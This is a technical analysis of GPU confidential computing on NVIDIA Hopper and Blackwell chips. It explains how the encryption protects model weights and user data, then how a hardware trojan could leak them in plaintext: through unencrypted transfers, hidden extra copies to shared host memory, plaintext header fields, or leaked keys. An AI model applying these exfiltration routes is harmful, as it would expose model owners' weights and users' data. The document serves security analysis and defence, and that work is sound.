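# Hardware trojans in GPUs that bypass confidential computing by writing plaintext to host memory

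## What GPU confidential computing protects, and why it must trust the GPU

GPU confidential computing is a set of hardware and firmware features that let a customer run an AI model on someone else's server while keeping the model and data secret from the server's operator. NVIDIA, the leading maker of GPUs (the parallel processors that run most AI), introduced it with its Hopper generation of data-center chips. NVIDIA's product page *Confidential AI Solutions* now also lists the later Blackwell and Rubin generations.

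Encryption protects data on its way to and from the GPU. Inside the GPU the data is readable, and only the chip's own circuits stop it from leaving unencrypted. A hardware trojan is a malicious change made to a chip during its design, fabrication or packaging. A trojan in the GPU could write readable data to ordinary server memory, where the operator's software could collect it without breaking the encryption.

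### The data, and why it is in plaintext inside the GPU

A language model's weights are the numbers that training produced. Anyone who has a copy of them and knows the architecture (the order and layout of the calculations) can run the model. When a user sends a prompt, software turns the text into numbers, and the GPU combines these with the weights layer by layer, producing intermediate results called activations. It stores some of them in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token (a word fragment that the model outputs). All of this data sits in memory as tensors, which are arrays of numbers with one or more dimensions. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists weights, activations, KV cache, prompts and generated tokens as the protected data.

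*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude developer Anthropic, distinguishes the model owner, who wants to keep the weights and architecture secret, from the data owner, who wants to keep the inputs and outputs secret. A service provider supplies the machines, and each party treats the others as potential attackers. The GPU processes both owners' secrets, so a trojan there could expose both.

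The GPU needs the unencrypted values of both the model's weights and the user's input to multiply them. Homomorphic encryption, a family of techniques for calculating on data that stays encrypted, would remove this requirement, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that it was not mature enough for AI inference at the scale and speed required. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, rates its computation speed as low.

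The plaintext sits in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which shares a package with the GPU. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding the layout of models in HBM, confidential computing controls who may read this memory but does not encrypt its contents. The GPU reads the weights on every pass through the model, and encrypting each read would slow it too much. Encryption protects data on the link to the CPU even if an attacker records all the traffic, but the protection of data in GPU memory depends on access control, which the GPU itself enforces.

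### The machine around the GPU

A cloud server runs many customers' virtual machines under a hypervisor, the program that divides the hardware among them. The hypervisor, the server's operating system and the management software together make up the host. On an ordinary server, the host can read everything in memory. Confidential computing prevents this by running the customer's work in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that the machine's owner and operating system cannot read. The Confidential Computing Consortium expects a TEE to provide assurance that outsiders cannot view or alter the data, or alter the running code.

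For GPU work, the TEE on the CPU side is a confidential virtual machine (CVM), built with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. Each CVM has its own temporary key, which an encryption engine in the CPU's memory controller uses to encrypt everything the CVM keeps in private memory (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, MLSys 2026).

The GPU is a separate device, usually connected to the CPU by PCIe, the standard high-speed link for add-in hardware. PCIe devices use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write system memory without the CPU copying the data. An IOMMU, a unit on the CPU side, controls which addresses each device can access. Devices cannot access a CVM's private pages, so the CVM usually marks some of its pages as shared, which opens them to both the GPU and the host, and uses them as a bounce buffer. The CVM encrypts data and places it in the buffer. The GPU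 then fetches the data and decrypts it inside its compute protected region, the part of GPU memory that the host cannot access. The GPU's copy engine encrypts results before they leave the GPU and return through the bounce buffer.

Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) write in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, the company's white paper on the feature, that anyone in the system can gain access to the shared pages, and that confidentiality holds "provided that the data in these nonsecure pages remains encrypted". The GPU is responsible for encrypting the data it sends to the CPU.

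A system's trusted computing base (TCB) is the set of parts that must behave correctly for its security to hold. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, divides it into a "Manufacturer TCB", the chip hardware and its firmware, and a "User-provided TCB", the code that the customer runs. The paper is about CPUs, but the division largely applies to GPUs too. The main attraction of confidential computing is that it removes the hypervisor and host operating system from the TCB, but it cannot remove the hardware that isolates the workload. The Confidential Computing Consortium argues for hardware-based protection because a breach in a lower layer can undo security in any layer above it. By the same reasoning, the chip itself has no lower layer to check it. Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU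 Systems*, note that, unlike the security of cryptographic methods such as homomorphic encryption, the security of a trusted execution environment (TEE) depends on trust in the manufacturer and is hard to analyze and prove rigorously.

(Some of the literature on GPU attacks, Wang and Oswald's survey included, also uses "trojan" for a program that secretly signals to another program through a shared resource. That is a software process running on an honest chip, and a different problem.)

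### The official threat model

A threat model states which attackers a system should withstand. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe NVIDIA's, which covers software attacks, basic physical attacks, cryptographic attacks, and the rollback or replay of software and data. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service. Gu and colleagues, who work outside NVIDIA, describe the same model and give more detail on the attacker's powers.

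| Attacker's power | Nertney and Mandakolathur | Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the host's software | In scope | In scope, including boot firmware, hypervisor and peripheral devices |
| Reading or altering PCIe traffic | In scope, including bus analyzers and interposers | In scope |
| Managing the GPU from the host | Access to tenant data locked out; remaining paths give card health only | In scope: the attacker may flash firmware, reassign the GPU to another CVM or unplug it |
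| Invasive probing of the chip | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Denial of service | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| A misbehaving GPU | A threat to other virtual machines and to CVM memory it should not access | Side channels, isolation flaws and code injection; the chip's security engines count as trusted |
| A chip altered during manufacture | Not listed | Not listed |

The two accounts agree on nearly everything, which is some evidence that they are accurate, because Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct much of the system themselves. They worked on a server with AMD processors and H100 GPUs, added tracing code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepted calls from the closed-source ones and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. They could not inspect the firmware inside the GPU, and they could not determine which of two security processors on the chip sets up confidential mode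 and produces the attestation report (the signed statement by which the GPU identifies itself and its firmware). They concluded that this makes no difference to security, because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. That is correct under the official threat model, but the difference could matter a great deal if one of the two processors contained a trojan.

In NVIDIA's white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur use the phrase "malicious GPU" when explaining how the IOMMU and the CPU's protections keep a GPU out of memory it should not access. They do not consider a GPU that leaks the data the customer deliberately gave it. They also write that hardware vendors provide ways to detect meaningful modification of the hardware during shipping. This addresses tampering between the factory and the data center, but a trojan inserted during design or at the foundry would already be part of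 the chip when it shipped.

The Confidential Computing Consortium, whose charter NVIDIA says aligns with its own goals, explicitly places "attacks at chip manufacturing time" out of scope, along with attacks while a manufacturer is injecting or generating a chip's keys. Among supply-chain attacks, it keeps only "gross" changes in scope, such as an added debugging port. Its reasoning is economic, since confidential computing aims to make an attack by the platform's owner not worth the effort. The Consortium concedes that nation-states may weigh this differently.

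MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026), a public review draft from the American research nonprofit, assumes that hardware including NVIDIA's technology "functions as specified and is not compromised at the silicon level". MITRE adds that its framework could not detect forged measurements if the silicon root of trust were compromised. ANSSI also explicitly places attackers at the manufacturer or in its supply chain, including state-level ones, out of scope. The agency mostly has in mind attackers who obtain the secret keys stored in the hardware, a narrower threat than a trojan, but its stated assumption of an uncompromised Manufacturer TCB excludes both.

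*Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) considers extending the threat model to include the supply chain, but rates this as less likely than the alternatives because it would require new TEE designs.

The exclusion is still reasonable, because every security product has to leave some threats out of scope and a hostile cloud administrator is a far more common worry than a hostile foundry. But the promise that the operator cannot read the data depends on the chip matching NVIDIA's design, and on that design being what NVIDIA believes it to be.

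### Planted flaws as a recognized risk

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider more risks than the official threat model does. They separate risks that a builder introduces through poor design or configuration from systemic risks that come with the confidential computing components themselves. The systemic risks include flaws in the accelerator's protections, such as one that makes confidential GPU memory readable through the CPU. They also include "vendor-side supply-chain risks", in which a vendor's product may arrive with malicious functionality because someone manipulated its source code, or replaced or tampered with hardware before installation. They write that all the earlier examples of flaws apply here too, "except in this case, the flaws are planted".

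This is the closest that any of these documents comes to discussing a trojan in a GPU, but it is only a category in a list of risks, with no mechanism or estimate of likelihood. The remedies that Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest for systemic risks fit accidental flaws better than sabotage. They advise monitoring for disclosed vulnerabilities and installing patches promptly, and for the most sensitive models they pass on a recommendation to employ experts who look for unknown flaws. A firmware patch might block a trojan that someone had already found, but it cannot remove the trojan's circuit from the chip.

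The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* sets out five levels of security and, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarize it, strongly recommends confidential computing for the top two. Those levels are for models with dangerous capabilities, and the highest should withstand the most capable nation-states. But those states are also the attackers best placed to corrupt a chip supply chain, and confidential computing treats supply-chain attacks as out of scope. RAND also asks for an audit of the code inside the TEE, but that audit would not cover the circuits that run it.

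### What the attack would require

Plaintext can escape by this route only if four conditions hold. The GPU must contain a trojan that can read tensors from the protected region and send them out unencrypted, because otherwise the host sees only ciphertext. The GPU must also be able to write to a page of host memory that the host can read, which excludes a CVM's private pages. Software on the host must find the data and copy it before it is overwritten. Finally, that software needs a way to send the data off the server.

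Some of these conditions are easier to meet than others. The official threat model assumes a hostile host, which means the attacker already has the collector. Shared pages exist in normal operation wherever a system uses bounce buffers. How hard it is to get the data out depends on who the attacker is, because an operator stealing from its own customers controls the network, while an intruder on the operator's machines may have to get past the operator's monitoring. Confidential computing therefore depends mainly on the GPU not containing a trojan.

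Nobody has publicly reported a case of this attack or demonstrated the whole chain on a data-center GPU. Recent news about AI hardware covers related problems. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, points to GPU memory exploits, server firmware bypasses and counterfeit chips. Counterfeits are relevant to the first condition because they show that buyers can receive chips they did not order, but a counterfeit need not contain a trojan. Lyngaas (2026), in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, reports on attacks that damaged chatbots' answers, which is a failure of integrity rather than the failure of secrecy discussed here.

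On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip for the Chinese market (Fortune, 2025). This is the best-known accusation of a GPU backdoor, but the concern was that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely, rather than bypass confidential computing. NVIDIA denied the accusation, writing in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs do not and should not have such features. The denial may well be accurate about NVIDIA's own intentions, but it is much weaker evidence against a trojan that someone else in the supply chain added without the company's knowledge.

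## How the GPU encrypts data that leaves its protected memory

In confidential mode, tensors may leave the GPU's protected memory only through units that encrypt them first. If those units work as designed, a hostile host that copies everything in the shared pages gets only ciphertext and some housekeeping data. This section follows one weight tensor from the customer's CVM into the GPU, and one result back out.

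The tensor goes to the compute protected region (CPR), which takes up most of the GPU's memory. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the MLSys study, gives 90% as an example. The rest holds encrypted commands and, on servers where several GPUs work together, encrypted data passing between them, according to *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), a conference talk by NVIDIA and Microsoft staff.

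### Booting the GPU and agreeing on keys

The host turns the GPU's confidential mode on or off by changing a setting stored on the card. The change takes effect only when the GPU resets. During the reset, according to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, firmware wipes the GPU's memory and any old keys, sets up the firewalls around the CPR, and only then opens the PCIe link.

Four kinds of unit on the chip divide the security work. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first, running code from read-only memory inside the GPU. *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, a page of the Linux kernel documentation, describes the next steps on Hopper and Blackwell chips. The driver gives the FSP the location of the next piece of firmware, along with a hash and a digital signature. The FSP starts that firmware only if the signature is valid, and the firmware then checks and starts the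 main program of the GPU System Processor. On some cards, a separate security chip checks the FSP's own firmware.

The GPU System Processor (GSP) initializes the hardware and manages its resources. It takes commands only from NVIDIA's kernel-mode driver, which runs inside the CVM, and it has its own encryption hardware.

The Secure Processor (SEC2) checks and decrypts data and commands that arrive from the CVM, but it cannot encrypt data. It also erases memory that a program has released and, according to NVIDIA's patents, creates the CPR.

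The GPU's copy engines move data in bulk between its memory and the rest of the machine, and they can encrypt and decrypt that data. Software addresses them as "logical" copy engines, which control the physical ones, and an H100 supports secure transfers on eight of these.

Before any tensor moves, the CVM and the GPU need secret keys that the host does not have, even though the host can monitor the memory and wiring that carry their messages. They use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices and setting up secure channels. The driver starts the exchange and the GSP answers. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe its core as a Diffie-Hellman exchange. In the textbook version, both sides know a prime number p and a base g. The driver picks a secret a and sends gᵃ mod p, while the GPU picks a secret b and sends gᵇ mod p. Each side raises the number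 it received to the power of its own secret, which gives both gᵃᵇ mod p. A host that records both messages cannot feasibly calculate that value. SPDM also authenticates the GPU, so the host cannot pose as the GPU and run a separate exchange with each side.

The two sides derive 44 session keys from the shared secret, which Gu and colleagues list in full:

- The GSP has six. Two protect commands and replies (one for each direction), two protect memory transfers, and two protect reports of memory errors.
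- SEC2 also has six, in three pairs. Each pair has one key for encrypting data and one for signing it. One pair serves ordinary programs, another serves the kernel-mode drivers, and the last serves memory erasure. All six protect traffic toward SEC2, since it cannot encrypt anything to send back.
- The copy engines have 32. Each of the eight logical engines has separate keys for the two directions of travel and for two levels of software privilege, which gives 8 × 2 × 2.

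Separate keys limit the damage if one leaks, but they protect much less against a compromise of the shared secret, because all 44 are derived from it. NVIDIA (2025) warns in its *Secure AI Operations Guide* that unloading the driver destroys the keys, and that the GPU will not start a new session until a reset has wiped it.

### What the encryption prevents

The GPU and the CVM encrypt data with AES-GCM, a widely used method that hides a message and reveals any tampering. It uses a secret key, an initialization vector (IV) and an authentication tag.

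The key prevents reading. AES-GCM uses the key K and the IV to generate a stream of bits, S(K, IV), that looks random and is as long as the message. The sender combines this stream with the plaintext P, flipping each bit of P where the stream has a 1, to produce the ciphertext C:

C = P ⊕ S(K, IV)

The receiver generates the same stream and applies it again to restore P. NVIDIA uses 256-bit keys, which are too long to guess by trial and error.

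The IV is a 96-bit number that the sender advances after each message, and it doesn't need to be secret. Without it, two identical tensors would produce identical ciphertexts, and the host could tell that the GPU had received the same data twice. Reusing an IV with the same key is worse, because both messages would be encrypted with the same keystream. XORing the ciphertexts would cancel the keystream, giving C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂, and an attacker who knew one message could work out the other. NVIDIA's software therefore replaces the key before the IVs run out.

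The authentication tag lets the receiver detect changes to the ciphertext. The sender calculates the tag from the key, the IV and the ciphertext, and the receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ. With encryption alone, an attacker could alter a model weight without being able to read it, because flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext.

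The tag and the IV together also stop replays, in which an attacker records a valid message and sends it again later. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the receiver sets the IV from its own count of messages, whatever IV the sender used. By the time an old message arrives again, the count has increased, so the tag no longer matches.

These protections apply only to messages that the sender encrypts, so the CVM cannot use them to detect whether the GPU has also written an unencrypted copy of the data elsewhere.

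### The weight's journey in

The customer's program calls CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running general-purpose programs on GPUs, to copy the weight tensor from the CVM's private memory to the GPU. CUDA's driver, which also runs inside the CVM, encrypts the tensor and places the ciphertext in the bounce buffer. A copy engine reads the buffer by DMA, checks the tag, decrypts the tensor and writes the plaintext into the CPR.

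Measurements confirm that the CPU does the encryption at the CVM's end. In a test on confidential Blackwell GPUs, Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, stopped the CVM's encryption library from using the CPU's built-in AES instructions. Combined transfer speed in both directions fell from 40.4 to 5.5 gigabytes per second.

Copying data through the bounce buffer is slow. On a B300, one of NVIDIA's fastest Blackwell chips, a single program context (the GPU's equivalent of a process) loaded data at 55.5 gigabytes per second in ordinary mode and 11.3 in confidential mode. Each copy also had a fixed overhead of about 330 microseconds. Loading GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, took 287 seconds with the standard loader. Yin and Wang cut this to 8.4 seconds by spreading the work over several contexts.

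Computation that stays inside the GPU runs at almost the same speed in confidential mode. Yin and Wang ran 96,000 consecutive matrix multiplications over 6.4 gigabytes of weights, without any communication with the CPU. This took 7.04 seconds in confidential mode and 7.03 seconds in ordinary mode. A separate test of memory access ran about 9% slower in confidential mode. The near-identical times for matrix multiplication fit *CloakLM*'s account that GPU memory is unencrypted, but they don't prove it, because a fast enough cipher in the memory controller might also go unnoticed. NVIDIA's own statement that it does not encrypt this memory is stronger evidence.

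The weight crosses the encrypted link once, then stays in the CPR in plaintext for as long as the model is running, which may be days or weeks.

### Keeping the compute engines inside

The GPU's compute engines, which do the multiplication, have no encryption hardware for data leaving the CPR. If they could write to the bounce buffer directly, a bug in the customer's own program could expose the model to the host. Confidential mode therefore allows only the DMA engines to read or write outside the CPR, and only with encryption switched on, according to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud.

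Gu and colleagues report that once a compute engine has accessed the CPR, the hardware blocks the engine from all memory outside it. An attempt to reach that memory triggers a memory fault, an error that stops the access. They attribute the enforcement to the copy engines working with the GPU's memory management unit, which translates the addresses that programs use into physical locations.

NVIDIA had already used a similar rule to protect films. Its GPUs keep decoded video frames in a protected region. Any engine that reads from this region, except the one that drives the display, faults if it tries to write elsewhere.

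A copy engine has fewer restrictions than a compute engine because it has to move data across the CPR's boundary. It encrypts data going from the CPR to outside memory, and decrypts and checks data coming in. Gu and colleagues add that it may also copy plaintext within the CPR or between two places outside it. Since copy engines don't encrypt every transfer, the customer relies on the chip to apply encryption correctly whenever data crosses the boundary.

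### The result's journey out

When the model finishes its calculation, the result is in the CPR as plaintext. A copy engine encrypts it with the key for traffic from the GPU to the CVM, adds an authentication tag and writes the ciphertext to the bounce buffer by DMA. The CUDA driver copies the ciphertext into the CVM's private memory, checks the tag and decrypts the result.

Results are small, often just a few tokens at a time. Transfers are much larger when the serving software runs short of GPU memory and moves part of the KV cache to the CPU side until a user's conversation resumes. Yin and Wang found that confidential mode more than doubled the delay when the software brought this data back. Weights rarely need to leave the GPU, because the CVM already had a copy when it loaded the model.

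Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's driver release 590 still supports encrypted transfers only through bounce buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell, although a newer standard called TDISP is meant to let the GPU access the CVM's private memory directly.

### Testing the register firewall

On an ordinary server, the host can also access the GPU's memory and registers directly. Registers are small storage locations that hold settings and status information, and software normally controls a PCIe device by reading and writing them. In confidential mode, a PCIe firewall blocks the host from accessing the CPR and most of the registers. NVIDIA calls the part that hides registers the BAR0 decoupler, after BAR0, the address window through which they appear.

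Gu and colleagues tested the decoupler on an H100. Their program, acting as a hostile host, scanned the entire 16 MB window twice, first with the GPU in ordinary mode and then in confidential mode. Each scan took about 4.2 million four-byte reads.

| Response | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 reads) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

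The number of reads that returned a non-zero value fell from about 333,000 in ordinary mode to 1,042 in confidential computing mode. This reduction of more than 99% is good evidence that the firewall works against a host that tries to read the GPU's settings. It is also a better measure than the one Gu and colleagues give in their conference slides, where they report that the decoupler hides 99.78% of control registers. Their figure is a little generous because most of those addresses returned errors in ordinary mode too, and some may not correspond to any register.

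Nobody outside NVIDIA knows what all of the 1,042 remaining fields do. Some must support basic management, such as resetting the card. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to document the fields and explain why the host needs them. The scan tested only whether the host could read registers. It did not test whether the host could write to them, and it could not test what the GPU sends out unprompted.

### What the host can read in the shared buffers

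Gu and colleagues then identified six paths by which data moves between the CVM and the GPU, and examined how well each one protects that data.

| Data path | What it carries | Protection | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Management commands and replies | Contents encrypted | Addresses, queue positions and message headers |
| GSP memory transfers | Small blocks of data | Encrypted | Timing that hints at the size of a transfer |
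| Memory faults | Reports of invalid memory accesses | Encrypted | A pointer that moves with each new report |
| Unified virtual memory | Commands that manage memory shared by the CPU and GPU | Mostly encrypted or held in the CPR | SEC2's setup commands, queue positions and completion signals |
| Memory scrubbing | Commands to erase released memory | Signed, not encrypted | The commands and completion signals |
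| CUDA | Weights, user data and GPU programs | Encrypted, as far as they could tell | Unknown |

The clearest leak was in the commands to the GSP. Gu and colleagues identified 1,588 types of command from NVIDIA's published code, then examined the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a hostile operator could. The commands were encrypted, but the metadata around them was not. A table of 129 memory addresses pointed to every part of the queues, and the headers showed which message was active and how many pieces it had. For messages with more than one piece, this was often enough to identify the type of command. The host could also change the markers for where to read and write next, which might let it repeat, reorder or skip commands, though it could not forge new ones.

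The timing leak was weaker. Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 memory transfers between the driver and the GSP over the life of one CVM. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so someone timing them could tell large transfers from small ones, but not much more.

Several of the other exposures occur because SEC2 has no key to encrypt messages to the CVM. Its completion signals therefore sit unprotected in shared memory, where the host can read them and may be able to alter them. Gu and colleagues could not find out why NVIDIA designed it this way. The danger is limited because SEC2 checks the signatures on its commands and should reject any that the host has changed.

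None of the plaintext they found contained weights, prompts or results. They conclude in their slides that the system "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it", which seems a fair reading of the evidence. They reported all of their findings to NVIDIA. Because a healthy system also puts some unencrypted metadata in shared memory, a monitor that looks for plaintext there to catch a misbehaving GPU would have to distinguish a leaked tensor from routine metadata.

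### What researchers could only infer

Weights travel through CUDA, the path that matters most for the model's secrecy. Gu and colleagues could examine this path least because CUDA's driver is closed-source. They got around this partly by intercepting the driver's calls to OpenSSL, the open-source library that performs the encryption, and they matched the keys it used to those of the copy engines and SEC2. But they label their account of how CUDA protects each type of data "reasoned speculation". NVIDIA's descriptions match this account for bulk transfers, so there is little reason to doubt that it is the intended design.

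The GPU's side is even harder to check, because its firmware is closed and no outside tool can follow the engines' work behind the PCIe link. How the engines divide the work is therefore partly inferred from the driver's messages and from patents whose claims are deliberately broad. When a user on NVIDIA's developer forum asked how the copy engines and SEC2 work together, NVIDIA replied that these are internal names for parts of the chip that it does not document further (*About CE and SEC2*).

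The public sources disagree on some basic points. In a 2024 thread on the same forum, a user asked whether SEC2 is also the chip's root of trust, the component on which all its other security checks rely. According to a reply that Gu and colleagues attribute to an NVIDIA engineer, SEC2 boots last, after the FSP and GSP. The Linux kernel documentation does not include SEC2 in the boot sequence for Hopper and Blackwell. Gu and colleagues found signs in the driver's code that, from Blackwell onward, SEC2 can start the GSP. According to the same forum reply, a section of the GSP signs attestation messages. Gu and colleagues considered two other candidates for that role.

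Some of these differences may come from changes between chip generations or from loose wording. Until NVIDIA explains them, an outsider cannot be sure which engine a trojan would have to compromise to break a particular protection.

The experiments also covered only the H100, with two driver versions, and Gu and colleagues could not test multi-GPU confidential mode on their server. NVIDIA has since changed some details, including the keys for memory scrubbing, and Blackwell may have unpublished differences.

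### Where each protection sits

Outsiders can check much of the CVM's half of this system by intercepting the encryption calls, reading the open-source parts of the driver and inspecting the bounce buffer. They can also be fairly sure that the GPU encrypts the results it sends through the buffer, because the driver would reject a result without a valid tag, but they cannot observe whether the GPU sends anything else.

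Every control that stops plaintext from leaving the CPR is inside the GPU. Controls outside the GPU can limit where it writes, but they do not check whether the data is encrypted.

| Protection | What enforces it | Location | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the host and devices out of the CVM's private pages | CPU, including the IOMMU | Outside the GPU | CPU makers' designs, in which researchers have found flaws |
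| Encrypting data on its way to the GPU | NVIDIA's driver and OpenSSL, in the CVM | Outside the GPU | Intercepted calls; Yin and Wang's test of the AES instructions |
| Allowing only signed firmware to run | FSP and the firmware it starts; a separate chip on some cards | Mostly inside the GPU | Driver code and Linux kernel documentation |
| Agreeing on session keys | Driver in the CVM, and the GSP | Both | Driver code |
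| Rejecting altered or replayed input | Copy engines, GSP and SEC2 | Inside the GPU | NVIDIA's descriptions |
| Hiding control registers from the host | BAR0 decoupler | Inside the GPU | Scan of an H100 by Gu and colleagues |
| Keeping the host out of the CPR | PCIe firewall | Inside the GPU | NVIDIA's descriptions; driver code that takes other routes |
| Keeping compute engines inside the CPR | Copy engines and the GPU's memory management unit | Inside the GPU | NVIDIA's descriptions |
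| Encrypting tensors that leave the CPR | Copy engines | Inside the GPU | NVIDIA's descriptions; valid tags on the data that the CVM receives |
| Rejecting altered or replayed results | Driver in the CVM | Outside the GPU | Intercepted calls |
| Erasing memory before the next customer | GPU firmware and SEC2 | Inside the GPU | NVIDIA's descriptions; signed commands in the driver |

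## How a trojan inside the GPU would defeat that encryption

NVIDIA designed the GPU to encrypt tensors that leave its protected memory, the compute protected region (CPR), but no other part of the server can force it to do so. A trojan in the GPU could therefore copy a tensor out of the CPR in plaintext without having to break AES, steal a key or forge an authentication tag.

There is no public demonstration of this attack, so the argument rests on descriptions of the design by NVIDIA and outside researchers. Smith and Ingram (2025) write in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that trojans in GPUs can let attackers extract information, but they take this claim from an earlier survey and describe no mechanism or experiment.

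### Why the cipher is no obstacle

An attacker who controls part of the GPU doesn't need the encryption key, because the data there is already in plaintext.

Four barriers separate a plaintext tensor in the CPR from the host:

1. The GPU's access rules keep the compute engines inside the CPR.
2. The copy engines encrypt whatever they move out of the CPR, a rule that they apply to themselves.
3. The PCIe firewall blocks requests that come from the host, whereas a DMA write starts inside the GPU.
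4. The IOMMU and the CPU's memory protections keep even a malicious GPU out of the CVM's private pages, but they leave the shared pages open.

A trojan in the right place could defeat any of the first three, which are all circuits in the same chip. The fourth is outside the GPU, but it checks only where a write goes.

Suppose the GPU encrypts a tensor P with key K and sends the ciphertext C and tag T to the CVM. AES-GCM guarantees that someone who sees C and T, but not K, learns nothing about P except its length. If a trojan in the GPU also writes P to shared memory, that guarantee still holds, but the host can read P directly.

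Giving the GPU sole control of the keys would not help, because the GPU would still hold the plaintext. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design in which only the accelerator can decrypt the model and the user's data, while the CPU passes along ciphertext. The customer would no longer have to trust the CPU, but the customer's software could also observe less of what the GPU does.

Auditing the customer's software doesn't solve the problem either. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the model owner to be able to confirm that the software does not copy the weights outside the protected boundary. They suggest letting every party read the source code, compile it and compare the results, which would expose any hidden additions. But customers can't check the GPU this way, because they can't manufacture an H100 to compare with the one in the server. A program could pass the audit and still run on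 a GPU that leaks its data. It would request an encrypted transfer and receive one, with no sign that the GPU had made another copy.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend logging every use of the service that holds the key to the stored weights. A trojan would leave no entry in that log, because it would take the weights after an authorized program had decrypted them.

### What the authentication tag proves

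A valid tag shows that a message the CVM expected came from a sender with the right key, unaltered and in the right order.

The customer also needs to know that the GPU has sent no plaintext anywhere else, but the CVM sees only the messages addressed to it. Those messages can arrive encrypted and intact even if the GPU has sent a plaintext copy elsewhere.

To harden the CVM, ANSSI advises customers to treat everything that enters a confidential workload from the host as untrusted, including data that reaches its device drivers. This protects the CVM from malicious input but does not stop the GPU from writing data elsewhere either.

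### A transfer sent without encryption

In the simplest failure, the GPU would skip encryption on a transfer that the CVM had requested. The CUDA driver would read plaintext instead of ciphertext from the bounce buffer, calculate the tag and get a mismatch. A full-length AES-GCM tag has 128 bits, so the chance of a random match is about 1 in 2¹²⁸. The driver should reject the data, and the customer's program would probably stop with an error.

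The customer would notice the failure quickly but might not recognize it as a leak, because a faulty link or a host tampering with the buffer would also cause a mismatch. By the time the error appeared, the host could already have copied the plaintext.

The amount of data at risk depends on what the program normally sends out of the GPU. That is usually a few tokens of output, sometimes part of the KV cache, and rarely any weights.

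Smith and Ingram cite Hermes, a 2021 attack in which people with physical access to a machine extracted entire neural networks from unencrypted PCIe traffic. A GPU trojan could not fully recreate those conditions, because software in the CVM encrypts the weights before the GPU receives them.

### An extra copy sent alongside the encrypted one

A trojan could instead leave the normal transfer unchanged and write a second, unencrypted copy of the data to another part of host memory. The CVM would still receive and decrypt valid ciphertext, so no cryptographic check would fail.

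The CVM might still detect side effects. Its own transfers could slow down if the copy took up much of the link, or one of its shared pages could change unexpectedly. If the copy went to host memory outside the CVM, the customer's software could not read that memory. The host could measure the extra traffic, but under the official threat model, the host is presumed hostile.

Security software inside the CVM would have little evidence of the trojan's writes. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026) recommends sensors in the CVM's operating system that block network connections to unapproved addresses. These sensors would not detect a DMA write from the GPU to host memory, because it is not a network connection made by the CVM.

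An extra copy could carry far more data than the other two failures, because it does not have to match the size or timing of a legitimate transfer. The H100s that Gu and colleagues tested have 80 GB of memory each, so a CPR that takes up 90% of it would hold 72 GB. If data left the GPU at the 55.5 GB per second that Yin and Wang measured when loading a B300 in ordinary mode, copying the whole CPR would take 1.3 seconds. At a thousandth of that speed, it would take about 22 minutes, still far less than the time a model usually stays loaded.

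These are best-case figures for an attacker, since real traffic would compete for the link and the speed is that of a newer chip. Even so, the link would have to be thousands of times slower to give the weights much protection.

### Data in fields that are already plaintext

Gu and colleagues found that message headers and other fields are unencrypted on an uncompromised system. A trojan that put secret data in those fields would not cause decryption to fail or send extra messages, so the CVM might not detect it.

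Authenticating the fields would not solve this. AES-GCM can protect unencrypted data from tampering by including it when calculating the authentication tag. But the GPU calculates the tag for its own messages, so a valid tag would show only that the GPU had written the field.

Encrypting the header fields would help more, because a trojan would have fewer places to put plaintext. If it wrote plaintext where the CVM expected ciphertext, decryption would fail. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the headers for another reason, to stop the host from watching or manipulating commands.

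These fields can carry little data, because the driver needs most of them to hold particular values. Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 transfers over the life of one CVM. If each had offered eight spare bytes, they could have carried about 35 kilobytes in total, and leaking 72 GB of weights at that rate would take about two million CVM lifetimes. The gap is very large, though this is only a rough illustration because a busy AI service exchanges many other messages.

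Restricting the volume of outgoing plaintext cannot guarantee that the weights stay secret, because a trojan could leak an encryption key instead of writing tensors to memory. *SENTAUR* (2024), a paper on using language models to assess hardware trojans, notes that trojans can extract secret keys. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long, and a host that obtained one could decrypt any traffic it had recorded under that key.

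### Weights and activations as targets

Weights do not change while a model is serving users, and the GPU rereads them on every pass, so an attacker could collect them in pieces and pick up any missed parts later. The attacker would need only one complete copy, which would stay useful for as long as the model was worth running.
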